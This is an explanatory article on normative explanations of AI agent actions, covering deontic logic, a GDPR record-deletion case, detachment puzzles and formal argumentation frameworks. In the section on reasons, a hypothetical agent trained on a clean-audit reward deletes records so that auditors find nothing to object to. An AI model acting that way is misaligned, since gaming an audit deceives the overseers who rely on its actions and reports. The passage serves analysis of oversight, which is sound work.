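# Normative explanations of AI behaviour: explaining an agent's actions by its obligations, permissions and arguments

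## What is a normative explanation of an AI system's behaviour?

A normative explanation of an AI system's behaviour gives the norms that applied to an action, the facts that made them apply, and what resolved any conflict between them. A norm is a rule that makes something obligatory, permitted or forbidden, often only under certain conditions. It may come from a statute, a contract, a company's policy or a moral code.

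Take an AI agent that manages customer records for a company. It deletes a record, although a contract with the customer seemed to require the company to keep it. The norms in this example come from a scenario that Benzmüller and Parent (2018), in *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning*, drew from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law:

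- The company must process personal data lawfully, for instance with the customer's consent.
- If it has processed the data lawfully, it must keep them as the contract requires.
- If it has processed the data unlawfully, it must erase them without delay.

Here the company had neither consent nor any other legal ground, so its processing was unlawful. The GDPR sets out the duties to process data lawfully (Article 5) and to erase it (Article 17). Benzmüller and Parent instead take the duty to keep the data from an agreement between the company and the customer, and the regulation has to coexist with that agreement.

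A normative explanation of the deletion would be roughly that the company had to erase the record because it must erase any data it processes without a legal ground, and it had no legal ground for processing this data. The contract did not prevent the deletion, because it requires the company to keep data only if the processing was lawful.

A shorter answer would leave out the part about the contract, which a reader who knows of the contract needs most. Van Berkel and Straßer (2024) illustrate this in *Towards Deontic Explanations Through Dialogue* with a driver who may overtake on the left despite a duty to drive on the right. A good answer states the permission and explains that the duty does not currently apply because overtaking is an exception to it.

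The contract did not require the company to keep the record, because the data had already been processed unlawfully and the agent could not undo that. It seemed to require this because the company ought to process data lawfully and ought to keep lawfully processed data, which suggests that it ought to keep these data. Whatever the merits of that reasoning in general, it fails once the breach has happened. The mistake is natural, since Benzmüller and Parent showed that standard deontic logic, the textbook logic of obligation, derives a contradiction from this same scenario.

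A rival norm can also apply but be overridden. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) uses a standard case from moral philosophy in which you can either keep a promise to meet a friend for dinner or save a drowning child. You ought to save the child, but the promise still explains why you feel that you need to apologise to your friend. In the deletion case, the duty to keep the record was never triggered, so it gives the company nothing to apologise for, though the company must still answer for the unlawful processing. If the contract had said "keep all records for six years", the agent would have needed a reason why the statute overrides the contract, and the customer might have had a complaint under the contract. Explaining only that the duty to erase took precedence would not distinguish between a duty that was never triggered and one that was overridden.

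### Why deletion was obligatory, and why the agent deleted

Van Berkel and Straßer use the term "deontic explanation" for an answer to a why-question about someone's obligations or permissions. Strictly speaking, the explanation of the deletion given so far is only a deontic explanation, because it shows why the company had to erase the record. It would still be true if a disk failure had destroyed the record, or if the agent ran a routine that deletes the record of every customer who has not logged in for a year.

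The data-protection rule does not by itself explain why the agent deleted the record. The GDPR puts the duty to erase on the controller, which is the company, so the explanation must also link that duty to the agent's task. Perhaps the company gave the agent the job of carrying out erasures. The agent must also have had the relevant fact among its inputs, and both the norm and the fact must have contributed to the deletion. A rough test is whether the agent would have kept the record if there had been a valid consent on file. If it would have deleted the record anyway, the rule still describes the company's duty but is the wrong explanation of the agent's decision.

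Some methods explain an action only by the agent's own beliefs, desires and preferences. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) covers agents that programmers build from beliefs, desires and intentions. It answers "why did you do X?" with a set of factors, each a belief, a desire or a "valuing" (a preference for one option over another). In its example, an agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there. The explanation of why it fetched its own card consists of six such factors, none of which is an obligation or permission to fetch it.

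For some agents, the two questions have nearly the same answer. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019) describes an agent that plans its actions under rules written in temporal logic, a logic for statements about what must hold always, eventually or next. When a user asks why it did one thing and not another, it cites the same rules it used to plan. It does this because its programmers built it that way, and one can't assume the same of a system that learned its behaviour from examples.

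### Normative, motivating and explanatory reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes three kinds of reasons. Normative reasons count in favour of an action, and motivating reasons are those the agent acts on. Explanatory reasons explain an action without necessarily justifying it and without being what motivated the agent.

A correct deletion done for a bad reason shows how the three kinds of reason differ. Suppose the developers trained the record-keeping agent with a reward for clean audits, and it deletes the record so that the auditor will find nothing to object to. The unlawful processing is still a normative reason for the deletion, since it counts in favour of deleting whether or not the agent considered it. The agent's motivating reason is that the auditor will find nothing. The reward in training is an explanatory reason, since it helps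 to explain the agent's behaviour, though it is not a consideration the agent acted on. (Whether an AI system can have motivating reasons is disputed; here the phrase can stand for whatever consideration steered the decision.) The Encyclopedia gives a human parallel, in which a government taxes sugary drinks. The tax will help to reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour, but the government may impose it because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks.

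The deletion was right, so a log that shows only the action and the matching rule will show no problem. But next month the same agent may delete a lawfully held record because an auditor might ask about it. An overseer, a person charged with judging, correcting or stopping the system, can use the normative reason to help decide whether this deletion should stand and the motivating reason to help decide whether to leave the agent running.

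Suppose the customer did consent, but a database error shows the consent as missing, so the agent deletes the record. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent in this position has a normative reason for what it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a man who is about to drink a glass of petrol that he believes is gin and tonic. Objectivists hold that only the facts count, so he has no normative reason to drink; perspectivists hold that his reasonable belief gives him one. For checking machines, the objectivist usage seems better, because the overseer then has to check the consent form and not just the agent's copy of it. Perspectivists do have a point, though, because an agent that applied the right rule to bad data needs a different repair from one that ignored the rule.

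In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) leave open which of these kinds of reason explainable AI should seek. Their running example is Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because of a neural network's credit score, and who on their view is entitled to a justifying reason. They also observe that people have always explained and justified their actions without knowing anything about the neural wiring of their brains, and they find it tempting to conclude that inspecting an AI system's internals is irrelevant to explaining it. The observation shows that people can give reasons without such knowledge, but not that those reasons are the ones that led them to act, and it is not obvious that they usually are.

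### Explanation and justification

Much of the confusion in this area comes from the word "justification". Lyon and van Berkel (2024) note in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* that, in ethics, an explanation gives the reasons why something happened, while a justification gives the reasons why it is good that it happened. They contrast this with a common definition in AI, where a justification is a type of explanation that gives the rationale behind each step of an inference. Under the AI definition, a proof that the company must erase the record is a justification even if one of its premises is false.

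AI researchers do not all follow that definition either. Knoks and Slavkovik quote a 2017 survey by Biran and Cotton as typical of how many in the field think. In that survey, a justification explains why a decision is a good one, and may or may not do so by describing how the system reached it. This is close to the ethicist's sense. In *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018), by contrast, "justified" is a technical term for an action whose supporting argument is accepted after all the arguments and counter-arguments are considered. An action can be justified in this sense and still be plainly wrong if the programmers forgot to include an argument.

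It seems best to reserve "justification" for an account of why an action was right or acceptable, whether or not that account describes how the decision came about. A full normative explanation must both justify the action and describe how the decision came about. In metaethics, the term has a different meaning, developed by Väyrynen, where a normative explanation is an account of why something has its normative features, such as why saving the child is the right thing to do.

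### Obligation, permission and breach

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out the traditional scheme, in which obligation, permission and prohibition can each be defined in terms of the others. An action is forbidden if there is an obligation not to do it, and permitted if there is no such obligation.

Logicians call this weak permission, which means only that nothing in the code prohibits the action. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) contrasts it with strong permission, where the code explicitly allows the action, typically as an exception to a general ban. For example, a customer grants a strong permission by letting an online shop use their personal data for shipping but not for anything unrelated to the order.

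The difference matters when an agent cites a permission. An overseer can look up a contract clause that allowed the action, but the claim that nothing forbade it concerns the whole body of rules and is only as reliable as the agent's list of them. Sometimes no rule covers the action. Before any law dealt with storing people's search data on a website, for example, its status may have been undecided, and the absence of a rule does not obviously amount to permission. A weak permission can also hide an unresolved conflict. Governatori and colleagues give the example of a park where one rule bars vehicles from entering and another requires them to enter in an emergency. If nobody has settled which rule is stronger, their logic establishes neither duty, so entering and staying out both count as weakly permitted.

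Most real norms are also defeasible, meaning that they hold by default but give way to a stronger or more specific consideration. Whoever places an order must pay for it, but generally not if the seller already owes them the same amount. Likewise, a court order to preserve the record as evidence would have overturned the conclusion that the company had to erase it, even though that conclusion was sound without the order.

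An exception of this kind leaves everyone blameless, unlike a contrary-to-duty obligation, which *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) describes as a secondary obligation that comes into effect when someone violates a primary one. The duty to erase is an example, since it arises only because the company broke its duty to process data lawfully. Van Berkel and Straßer want explanations to make clear which type of conflict is involved. Their example of an exception is a parking ban that does not cover medical personnel, and their example of a contrary-to-duty obligation is "don't be late, but if you are, not more than 10 minutes". The difference matters to the customer in the deletion case, who would learn from a full explanation that the company had been misusing the data.

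Whether erasing the record puts the company back in the right can depend on how the norms are written. Governatori and colleagues consider a customer who must pay an invoice within seven days, or else pay with 5% interest, or failing that with 10%. The customer pays late, with the 10%. If these are three separate rules, the customer has broken two of them. If they form one rule with an ordered list of fallbacks, which the researchers take to be the legal view, the customer has complied with the contract. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) describes a third possibility, closer to the deletion, in a law that gives an organisation a defence for illegally collecting personal information if it destroys the information before accessing it. The destruction excuses the collection but does not make it permitted. An agent that deleted the record and then reported that the company had done nothing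 wrong would be confusing an excuse with a permission.

### Where the work came from

Islamic scholars were comparing obligation with necessity, and permission with possibility, by the tenth century, and European logicians were doing so before the fourteenth. Ernst Mally made an early attempt at a symbolic logic of duty in 1926, but the subject became a branch of logic in its own right with Georg Henrik von Wright's work of 1951. Roderick Chisholm's 1963 puzzle about contrary-to-duty obligations then moved it away from the logic of necessity, from which it had developed. Researchers in AI and law later took up defeasible rules, exceptions and penalties, because statutes and contracts are full of them. Machine ethics, the attempt to build agents that behave in morally acceptable ways, also relied on logical methods for most of its history. Explainable AI added the demand for reasons that a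 person can follow. These lines of work came together rather late. In 2024 van Berkel and Straßer still complained that deontic logicians had worked almost exclusively on which obligations follow from a set of norms, and hardly at all on explaining why. The GDPR scenario has since become something of a classroom case, and *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) cites it as a real-world instance of Chisholm's puzzle. The recent trend in machine ethics is towards reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. One drawback, according to Knoks and Slavkovik, is that such an agent can offer no real justification for a decision beyond the uninformative "it maximized the reward".

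## Which norms and facts make an action obligatory or permitted?

The explanation of the deletion relies on an inference from the three data-protection norms and the fact that the processing was unlawful to the conclusion that the company must erase the record. Ciabattoni, Istenič Urh and Parent (2025), in *Deontic Explanations in Åqvist's Systems*, give a method for checking such inferences and turning them into explanations. The user writes the norms and facts as formulas, and an explanation of an obligation is a set of these formulas from which the obligation follows, with no unnecessary formulas included. Ciabattoni et al. first have to extend the logics they start from, because in those logics the duty to erase does not follow from the rule that imposes it.

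### Obligation as what holds in the best worlds

Lennart Åqvist's logics of conditional obligation rank possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could be, by how good they are. Their central formula, O(B/A), means "given A, B is obligatory". An A-world is a world in which A holds, and it is among the best A-worlds if no other A-world is better. O(B/A) is true when B holds in all the best A-worlds, and the corresponding permission, P(B/A), is true when B holds in at least one of them. The unconditional obligation O(B) is true when B holds in all the best worlds overall.

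Here l means "the company processed the data lawfully", e means "the company erases the data" and ¬ means "not". The duty to process the data lawfully is O(l), the duty to erase unlawfully processed data is O(e/¬l), and the duty to keep lawfully processed data is O(¬e/l). The fact of the breach is ¬l.

Two letters allow four kinds of world, and all three norms come out true if we rank these worlds by how many norms the company breaks in them:

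| World | Norms the company breaks | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful, kept | None | Best |
| Lawful, erased | The duty to keep | Middle |
| Unlawful, erased | The duty to process lawfully | Middle |
| Unlawful, kept | The duty to process lawfully and the duty to erase | Worst |

The processing is lawful in the best world, so lawful processing is obligatory, written O(l). The company keeps the data in the better of the two lawful worlds and erases it in the better of the two unlawful ones.

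Åqvist's system E requires only that the ranking of worlds count each world as at least as good as itself. System F adds that whenever A is true in some world, there is a best world among those where A is true. System G also requires that the ranking be transitive and that any two worlds be comparable.

### Minimal and complete explanations

The norms and facts the user has written down form a knowledge base. A set of sentences from it minimally explains a conclusion if the conclusion follows from that set and from no weaker set in the knowledge base. Ciabattoni and colleagues illustrate this with Austrian traffic law. One rule requires drivers to keep their lights on when the weather makes visibility poor, another requires lights in darkness, and a third imposes a toll for using federal highways. The two rules about lights minimally explain why drivers must have their lights on in bad weather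 or darkness. Adding the toll rule would not cancel this conclusion, because extra premises never do so in these logics, but the explanation would no longer be minimal because the toll rule is irrelevant.

The method can also explain violations. Someone violates O(B/A) when that norm holds, A is true and B is false. If a driver has the lights off in bad weather, the explanation of the violation consists of the two rules about lights and the facts that the weather is bad and the lights are off. In the deletion case, O(l) and ¬l explain why the company has violated its duty to process data lawfully. If the agent had kept the record, O(e/¬l), ¬l and ¬e would have explained a further violation.

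A conclusion may have several minimal explanations. For example, another Austrian rule requires low-beam headlights, front fog lights or both in poor visibility. The law permits low beams together with fog lights and low beams alone. Either permission is enough to explain why a driver may use low beams, so each is a minimal explanation. The complete explanation is the disjunction of all the minimal ones, here "because the law permits both lights together, or because it permits low beams alone". Someone who wants to change the rules needs the complete explanation, since repealing only one of the permissions would still leave drivers permitted to use low beams.

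### Why the duty to erase does not follow

Logicians call the step from a conditional obligation to an unconditional one detachment. They distinguish three forms:

- Factual detachment: from O(B/A) and A, infer O(B).
- Strong factual detachment: from O(B/A) and □A, infer O(B). Here □A means that A is settled, or true in every world in the model.
- Deontic detachment: from O(B/A) and O(A), infer O(B).

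Åqvist's systems support strong factual detachment and deontic detachment, but not plain factual detachment. The ranking in the table shows why. Suppose that in the actual world the company processed the data unlawfully, so that O(e/¬l) and ¬l are both true. Whether O(e) is true depends on the best worlds overall, not on which world is actual. In the best world the company processed the data lawfully and kept them, so O(e) is false. Deontic detachment still applies, and from O(l) and O(¬e/l) we can derive O(¬e), a duty to keep the data. The plain system can therefore explain a duty to keep the data, but not the duty to erase them.

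One might write the breach as □¬l instead of ¬l, since nobody can undo it, but this leads to a contradiction in F and G. Strong factual detachment gives O(e), as desired, but deontic detachment still gives O(¬e), so the company must both erase the data and keep them. F and G require that there be a best world, and the company cannot both erase and keep the data in that world. Everything follows from a contradiction, including every conditional obligation.

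In E the premises are consistent, but only in models with no best world, such as one where three worlds form a cycle, each better than the next. "The company erases the data in all the best worlds" is then true only because there are no best worlds, and so is any other claim about what happens in all the best worlds. Everything is therefore obligatory, including publishing the data. The explanations also go wrong, because O(l) and □¬l are now enough to explain the duty to erase without the erasure rule, and they would explain a duty to publish the customer's record just as well.

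Defenders of strong factual detachment argue that once the breach is a settled fact, nobody can make the processing lawful. They hold that since "ought" implies "can", the duty to process lawfully no longer applies and should be removed from the knowledge base. Ciabattoni and colleagues leave this option for future work because it requires a way of updating the knowledge base.

Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, take a similar approach using answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which rules and constraints pick out the acceptable worlds. They write an obligation as a constraint that stops applying once someone violates it. In Chisholm's puzzle, Jones ought to go and help his neighbours, and ought to tell them he is coming if he goes, but ought not to tell them if he doesn't go. When Jones doesn't go, the duty to go stops applying,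 and the only acceptable world is the one where he doesn't tell them.

This is simpler than ranking worlds and gives the right instruction, but it is less good for explaining, because one cannot cite a duty that no longer holds as the one someone broke. In *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, Parent (2026) recalls an older form of this objection, about a rule that a cottage must have no fence. If the rule disappears once there is a fence, it is unclear how the logic can represent that the owner has broken it.

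### Detaching a duty from a fact

Ciabattoni and colleagues trace the problem to an ambiguity in "B is obligatory". In Åqvist's systems, O(B) describes what ought to be the case when one has no information about the world. In that sense O(¬e) is correct, since someone who knew nothing of the breach should conclude that the company ought to keep the data. Another reading, on which B is obligatory given complete information, asks for more than anyone has. An agent needs to know what is obligatory given the information it currently has, so they define a detached obligation for this. B is obligatory, detached from the fact A, when five conditions hold:

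1. O(B/A) is true.
2. A is true.
3. A and B can be true together, so compliance is possible.
4. A can be true while B is false, so violation is possible.
5. A could have been false.

In the deletion case, the erasure rule meets condition 1 and the unlawful processing meets condition 2. The company can still erase the data or keep them (conditions 3 and 4), and it could have processed them lawfully (condition 5).

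Condition 4 is needed because O(A/A) is a theorem of these logics, since the best A-worlds are A-worlds. Without this condition, the company's unlawful processing would give the company a duty to process the data unlawfully. Condition 5 distinguishes the detached obligation from unconditional obligations, which need no detaching.

Under condition 3, if the company had stored the record on a medium that nobody can erase, it would have no detached duty to erase the record. This result makes sense for an agent choosing its next step, but a regulator might not accept it as an account of what the company owed the customer.

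With the possibility statements added to the knowledge base, the minimal explanation of the detached duty to erase is:

- the rule O(e/¬l),
- the fact ¬l,
- the possibility that the processing had been lawful, and
- the possibilities, given unlawful processing, of erasing the data and of not erasing them.

O(l) and O(¬e/l) also still explain O(¬e). This conclusion no longer contradicts the detached duty to erase, because that duty depends on the breach, while O(¬e) describes what ought to be the case given no information.

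### What the agent ought to do now

The agent still can't both erase the record and keep it. So Ciabattoni and colleagues add deliberative obligations, which are what someone should do now, given the settled facts. An action is deliberatively obligatory if the knowledge base leaves open whether it happens, an obligation to do it holds (either unconditionally or detached from a known fact), and no permission to do the opposite overrides that obligation by being more specific. A contrary permission detached from any known fact is more specific than an unconditional obligation, but to be more specific than an obligation detached from B, it must be detached from a known fact that entails B.

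Without any information on whether the processing was lawful, the company ought to process the data lawfully and to keep them. O(l) explains the duty to process lawfully, and O(l) together with O(¬e/l) explains the duty to keep. If we add ¬l, meaning that the processing was unlawful, lawful processing is no longer possible, so it is no longer something to aim at. The duty to keep also drops out, because in F and G the detached duty to erase implies a permission to erase. (E does not infer permission from obligation, so the user must add the permission by hand.) Only the duty to erase remains, and its explanation is the one listed for the detached duty.

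This gives the right answer for the right reason, but not all of the explanation that the customer needs. It leaves out the contract, because minimality keeps only the premises that yield the conclusion. That no more specific permission overrides the duty is a claim about the whole knowledge base, and no short list of premises can establish it. (The paper has a separate definition for contrastive questions, such as why the company must erase the record and not keep it.)

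The deliberative verdict also doesn't show whether the duty to keep gave way to an exception or to a breach, since a more specific permission defeats it in either case. That depends on whether the company violated a norm, and it did, because l was obligatory, O(l), but did not hold, ¬l. Ciabattoni and colleagues distinguish the context of deliberation, where one decides what to do, from the context of judgment, where one assesses what has already happened, and they concentrate on deliberation. That is enough for an agent deciding whether to delete, but an overseer reviewing the deletion is usually making a judgment.

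### Permissions and exceptions

The same construction explains strong permissions, which are those the knowledge base states or entails. An action is strongly permitted if it is still open, a permission for it holds unconditionally or comes from a known fact, and no obligation more specific than the permission forbids it.

Suppose another clause allows the company to keep unlawfully processed data that it needs as evidence in a lawsuit, and the company needs this record as such evidence. The clause's condition, unlawful processing plus a lawsuit, is more specific than unlawful processing alone, so the company no longer has a deliberative duty to erase the record. The clause, the two facts and the usual possibility statements explain why the company may keep it.

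Exceptions also cause a deeper problem for ranked worlds, which Parent illustrates with an example from the philosopher John Horty. You ought not to eat with your fingers, but if you are served asparagus, you ought to. The standard semantics then implies that you ought not to be served asparagus, merely because asparagus is an exception to the rule. Nobody eats with their fingers in the best worlds, but everybody does in the best asparagus worlds, so no asparagus world can be among the best overall.

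The deletion case has the same problem if we add a rule that a court order to preserve the record obliges the company to keep it. This rule and O(e/¬l) together entail that, given unlawful processing, there ought to be no court order. A program that generated explanations from this knowledge base could cite these two sensible rules as the reason the court should not have made the order.

Parent addresses this by ranking the worlds twice, by how good and how normal they are. In the ranking by goodness, breaking a general rule does not count against a world if someone there complies with a more specific rule that overrides it. Eating asparagus with your fingers is then no worse than eating something else with a fork. Parent also bars contrary-to-duty rules from overriding others. "If you kill, kill gently" is more specific than "do not kill" and conflicts with it, but it does not suspend the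 ban on killing.

Ranking worlds by normality also lets an explanation cite what is usually true. Ciabattoni and colleagues apply an earlier version of this approach to a dispute in which Austria accused Germany of discriminating against foreign drivers. Germany charged a road toll but gave owners of cars registered in Germany an equal tax benefit. Neither rule mentioned nationality, but most people with cars registered in Germany are German, and most people with cars registered elsewhere are not. From the two rules and these two generalisations, the logic derives that foreign drivers normally have to pay, while German drivers are normally permitted not to. The Court of Justice of the European Union reached the same conclusion and called it indirect discrimination.

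### Showing that an obligation does not hold

An overseer may also ask why the agent was not obliged to do something. This can be answered with a counter-model, a ranking of worlds that fits all the norms and facts but makes the supposed obligation false. Listing premises can't answer the question, since there are no premises from which the obligation follows. The table of four worlds, for example, satisfies all three data-protection norms, but in the best of the unlawful worlds the company erases the data, so a duty to keep unlawfully processed data does not follow from those norms. Ciabattoni and colleagues consider counter-models an advantage over argumentation, the main rival method, which does not assign truth conditions to norms and so cannot provide them.

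A counter-model proves that the obligation does not follow from what the user wrote down, which may be less than what the law requires. If lawyers are sure that the obligation exists, the counter-model suggests that somebody left out a norm, so it helps to find the mistake but does not explain the law.

Programs can find both kinds of answer. *Dyadic obligations* (Ciabattoni, Olivetti and Parent, 2024) gives a proof system for E in which a derivation explains why a norm holds and a failed derivation helps build a counter-model. *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (Parent and Benzmüller, 2023) translates the logics into higher-order logic, for which general-purpose theorem provers exist.

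*LEGO-like Small-Model Constructions for Åqvist's Logics* (Rozplokhas, 2024) shows that any formula with a counter-model has a fairly small one. Köll (2025) used this result in *SMT-Based Automated Reasoning for Åqvist's Deontic Logics* to build a tool on top of Microsoft's Z3 solver. The tool checks whether a formula is valid in any of Åqvist's systems. If the formula is invalid, the tool returns the smallest counter-model as text, a matrix or, for up to three worlds, a simple diagram. On invalid formulas it was up to 25 times as fast as Parent and Benzmüller's approach. A version of this work by Köll, Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas (2026), *SMT-Based Deontic Reasoning for Åqvist Logics*, appeared at a conference on automated reasoning.

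A fast solver helps because it checks only one inference at a time, and finding every minimal explanation of a conclusion may require testing many subsets of the knowledge base. A knowledge base of n sentences has 2ⁿ subsets.

### What the user has to supply

Someone first has to write the norms down, which takes more than copying out the statute. In the fog-light example, the three permissions had to be added explicitly, because Åqvist's logics do not infer from "use one of these or both" that the driver may choose. The statements about what is possible also have to be included.

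Even the choice of logic can affect the result. Suppose a driver with broken low beams enters a tunnel in poor visibility, and a special rule allows only low beams in tunnels. In G, but not in F, one can derive that the duty to use low beams or fog lights in poor visibility still holds when the low beams don't work. That duty now requires fog lights, which the tunnel rule forbids, so the two rules conflict in G. Ciabattoni and colleagues consider this the better representation, but a user who picked F would not see the conflict derived this way.

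The facts need as much care as the norms. In the deletion case, the hard legal question is whether the company had any legal ground for processing the data, but the answer, ¬l, is already assumed in the formalisation. If the agent has only a database entry to go on, ¬l is only its belief and may be wrong.

*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) distinguishes the best choice given an agent's information from the best choice given the facts. In its example, an autonomous car should move right when an emergency vehicle approaches from behind, but must not move right if there is a cyclist there. The car doesn't know whether there is one. Breaking the first rule carries a penalty of 1 and breaking the second a penalty of 2. Staying put is the safer choice given the car's information, because it incurs a certain penalty of 1, while moving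 right risks a penalty of 2. If the road was in fact clear, moving right would have incurred no penalty. An explanation of the car's decision therefore has to cite the possible cyclist, which the car could not rule out. Whether the cyclist was actually there belongs in an explanation of what would have been best.

Their approach replaces ranked worlds with conditional norms that the designer states explicitly, and it builds in factual detachment from the start. The agent then picks the option whose violated norms have the lowest total weight. This gives the right answer in the original deletion case for any positive weights, because erasing the record leaves the company with one violation, the unlawful processing, while keeping it would add a second.

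Weights matter more when two norms conflict and neither is more specific. Take again the variant in which the contract says "keep all records for six years", and suppose the record is two years old. One condition concerns the age of the record and the other the lawfulness of the processing, so neither entails the other. By the definition of Ciabattoni and colleagues, erasing and keeping are then both deliberatively obligatory, and each has a perfectly good minimal explanation. (If the two duties arose from the very same condition, E would allow both without contradiction, and the definition would make neither obligatory.)

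Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, defend this permissiveness, arguing that a more cautious logic would discard viable obligations too early. That is a fair point about listing the duties that might apply. But an agent that may cite either duty can justify whatever it does, and an overseer who sees only one of the two explanations will not know that the duties conflicted. Ciabattoni and colleagues deliberately leave such conflicts unresolved, whereas some argumentation methods let the user set priorities among norms. Engesser and Ciabattoni's weights would also resolve them, but the customer could still ask why the duty to erase should weigh more than the contract.

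## How does argumentation decide which norm prevails, and explain why?

Suppose again that the contract obliges the company to keep all records for six years, while data-protection law obliges it to erase this one. The logic of Ciabattoni and colleagues gives a good explanation of each duty but doesn't settle which prevails. Formal argumentation treats the reasons for keeping the record and for erasing it as arguments that attack each other, and uses rules to determine which arguments to accept. An explanation can then give the winning argument, the objections to it and the replies that defeat them.

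### Arguments and attacks

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a way to evaluate arguments without looking at their content. An argumentation framework, in Dung's sense, is a set of arguments together with a record of which argument attacks which. Take three arguments about the customer's record:

- Keep: the contract requires the company to keep lawfully processed data, so it must keep this record.
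- Unlawful: the company had no legal ground for processing the data, so the contract's condition is not met.
- Consent: there is a signed consent form in a filing cabinet, so the company did have a legal ground.

Consent attacks Unlawful, and Unlawful attacks Keep. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. It defends an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument. A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. Keep on its own is not admissible, because it does not attack Unlawful, but Keep and Consent together are.

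The grounded extension is the most cautious set. Building it starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, then repeatedly adds any arguments that the set defends until none are left to add. Here Consent goes in first, then Keep, so the company must keep the record. Every framework has exactly one grounded extension, though it may be empty.

A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not contained in any larger admissible set. In the conflict with the six-year clause, "keep the record" and "erase the record" attack each other, and nothing attacks a third argument, "log the decision". The grounded extension contains only the argument for logging, but there are two preferred extensions, one with logging and keeping and the other with logging and erasing.

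A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. Both preferred extensions in the last example are stable, but some frameworks have no stable extension. Suppose Ana has cancelled Ben's instruction to the agent, Ben has cancelled Carla's, and Carla has cancelled Ana's. Then "follow Ana's instruction" attacks "follow Ben's instruction", which attacks "follow Carla's instruction", which attacks "follow Ana's instruction". Any two of these arguments conflict, and none defends itself against its attacker, so only the empty set is admissible. The empty set is therefore the grounded extension and the only preferred extension, but it isn't stable because it doesn't attack the three arguments outside it.

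### Some extensions or all of them

When there are several extensions, an argument is credulously acceptable if it belongs to at least one of them and sceptically acceptable if it belongs to all. In the six-year case, keeping and erasing are both credulously acceptable, but neither is sceptically acceptable. Rotolo and Sartor (2023), in *Argumentation and explanation in the law*, suggest that a sceptical approach may suit the law best when norms conflict and no priority resolves the conflict, especially where obligations or sanctions are at stake. The drawback is that a sceptical agent then has no duty to keep or erase the record, and somebody else has to decide.

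A conclusion is sceptically accepted in a weaker sense if every extension contains some argument for it, and in a stricter sense if the same argument for it appears in every extension. Van Berkel and Straßer (2022) illustrate the difference with a dilemma in *Reasoning With and About Norms in Logical Argumentation*. Smith ought to return a borrowed weapon to a colleague, but also ought to prevent the crime that the colleague is planning to commit with it. One extension supports returning the weapon and the other supports preventing the crime, so each gives a different reason why Smith ought to do at least one of the two. Smith therefore has this either-or duty in the weaker sense but not in the stricter one. The stricter sense seems better for explanation, since otherwise an agent could have a duty without any single reason for it that holds in every extension.

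### The deletion as a set of arguments

Van Berkel and Straßer also give a method for building the arguments, called the Deontic Argumentation Calculus. A norm is a pair (A, B), meaning "given A, B is obligatory". With l for lawful processing and e for erasure, as before, and ⊤ for a condition that always holds, the three norms are:

- (⊤, l), the duty to process the data lawfully,
- (l, ¬e), the duty to keep lawfully processed data, and
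- (¬l, e), the duty to erase unlawfully processed data.

Every other statement is labelled as a fact, an obligation or a constraint. Obligations must be consistent with the constraints. Here ¬l is a fact, and it is also a constraint because the question is what the company should do now that it can no longer process the data lawfully.

The calculus produces two types of argument. The first gives reasons for an obligation. For example, from the fact ¬l and the norm (¬l, e), it follows that the company must erase the data. The second gives reasons why a norm is inapplicable. If some premises lead to an obligation that contradicts a constraint, or to obligations that contradict each other, at least one of the norms among those premises cannot be applied. For each of these norms, the calculus produces an argument from the remaining premises that the norm is inapplicable. This argument attacks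 every argument that uses the norm.

The paper's own example is Chisholm's puzzle, which has the same structure as the deletion: lawful processing takes the place of Jones going to help the neighbours, and keeping the data takes the place of telling them. Carrying over the arguments that van Berkel and Straßer list for the puzzle in their later paper on dialogue gives this framework:

| | Premises | Conclusion | Attackers |
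|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fact ¬l, norm (¬l, e) | The company must erase the data | 5 |
| 2 | Constraint ¬l | (⊤, l) is inapplicable | None |
| 3 | Norm (⊤, l) | The company must process the data lawfully | 2, 7 |
| 4 | Norms (⊤, l) and (l, ¬e) | The company must keep the data | 2, 6, 7 |
| 5 | Fact ¬l, norms (⊤, l) and (l, ¬e) | (¬l, e) is inapplicable | 2, 6, 7 |
| 6 | Fact ¬l, norms (⊤, l) and (¬l, e) | (l, ¬e) is inapplicable | 2, 5, 7 |
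| 7 | Fact ¬l, norms (l, ¬e) and (¬l, e) | (⊤, l) is inapplicable | 5, 6 |

(Their list also has an argument that the three norms are jointly inapplicable, which doesn't affect the result.)

Argument 5 is the customer's best objection to the deletion. It consists of the reasoning that made the contract seem to require keeping the data, plus the conclusion that the erasure rule must give way. Argument 2 defeats it because Argument 5 starts from a duty that the company can no longer fulfil.

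Computing the grounded extension starts with argument 2, which has no attackers. It attacks arguments 3, 4, 5 and 6, which all use the norm (⊤, l). That removes the only attacker of argument 1 and both attackers of argument 7. The accepted set is therefore 1, 2 and 7, so the company must erase the data. This set is also the only preferred extension and the only stable one.

The calculus also distinguishes a duty that was never triggered from one that was overridden. No accepted argument concludes that the contract's norm, (l, ¬e), is inapplicable, because argument 6, which would show this, fails. The contract is still in force, and argument 7 uses it as a premise, but nothing triggers it. With the six-year clause, however, two facts, the unlawful processing and the age of the record, trigger two incompatible duties, and each norm supplies an argument that the other is inapplicable. This gives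 two stable extensions, and in each, one norm is overridden.

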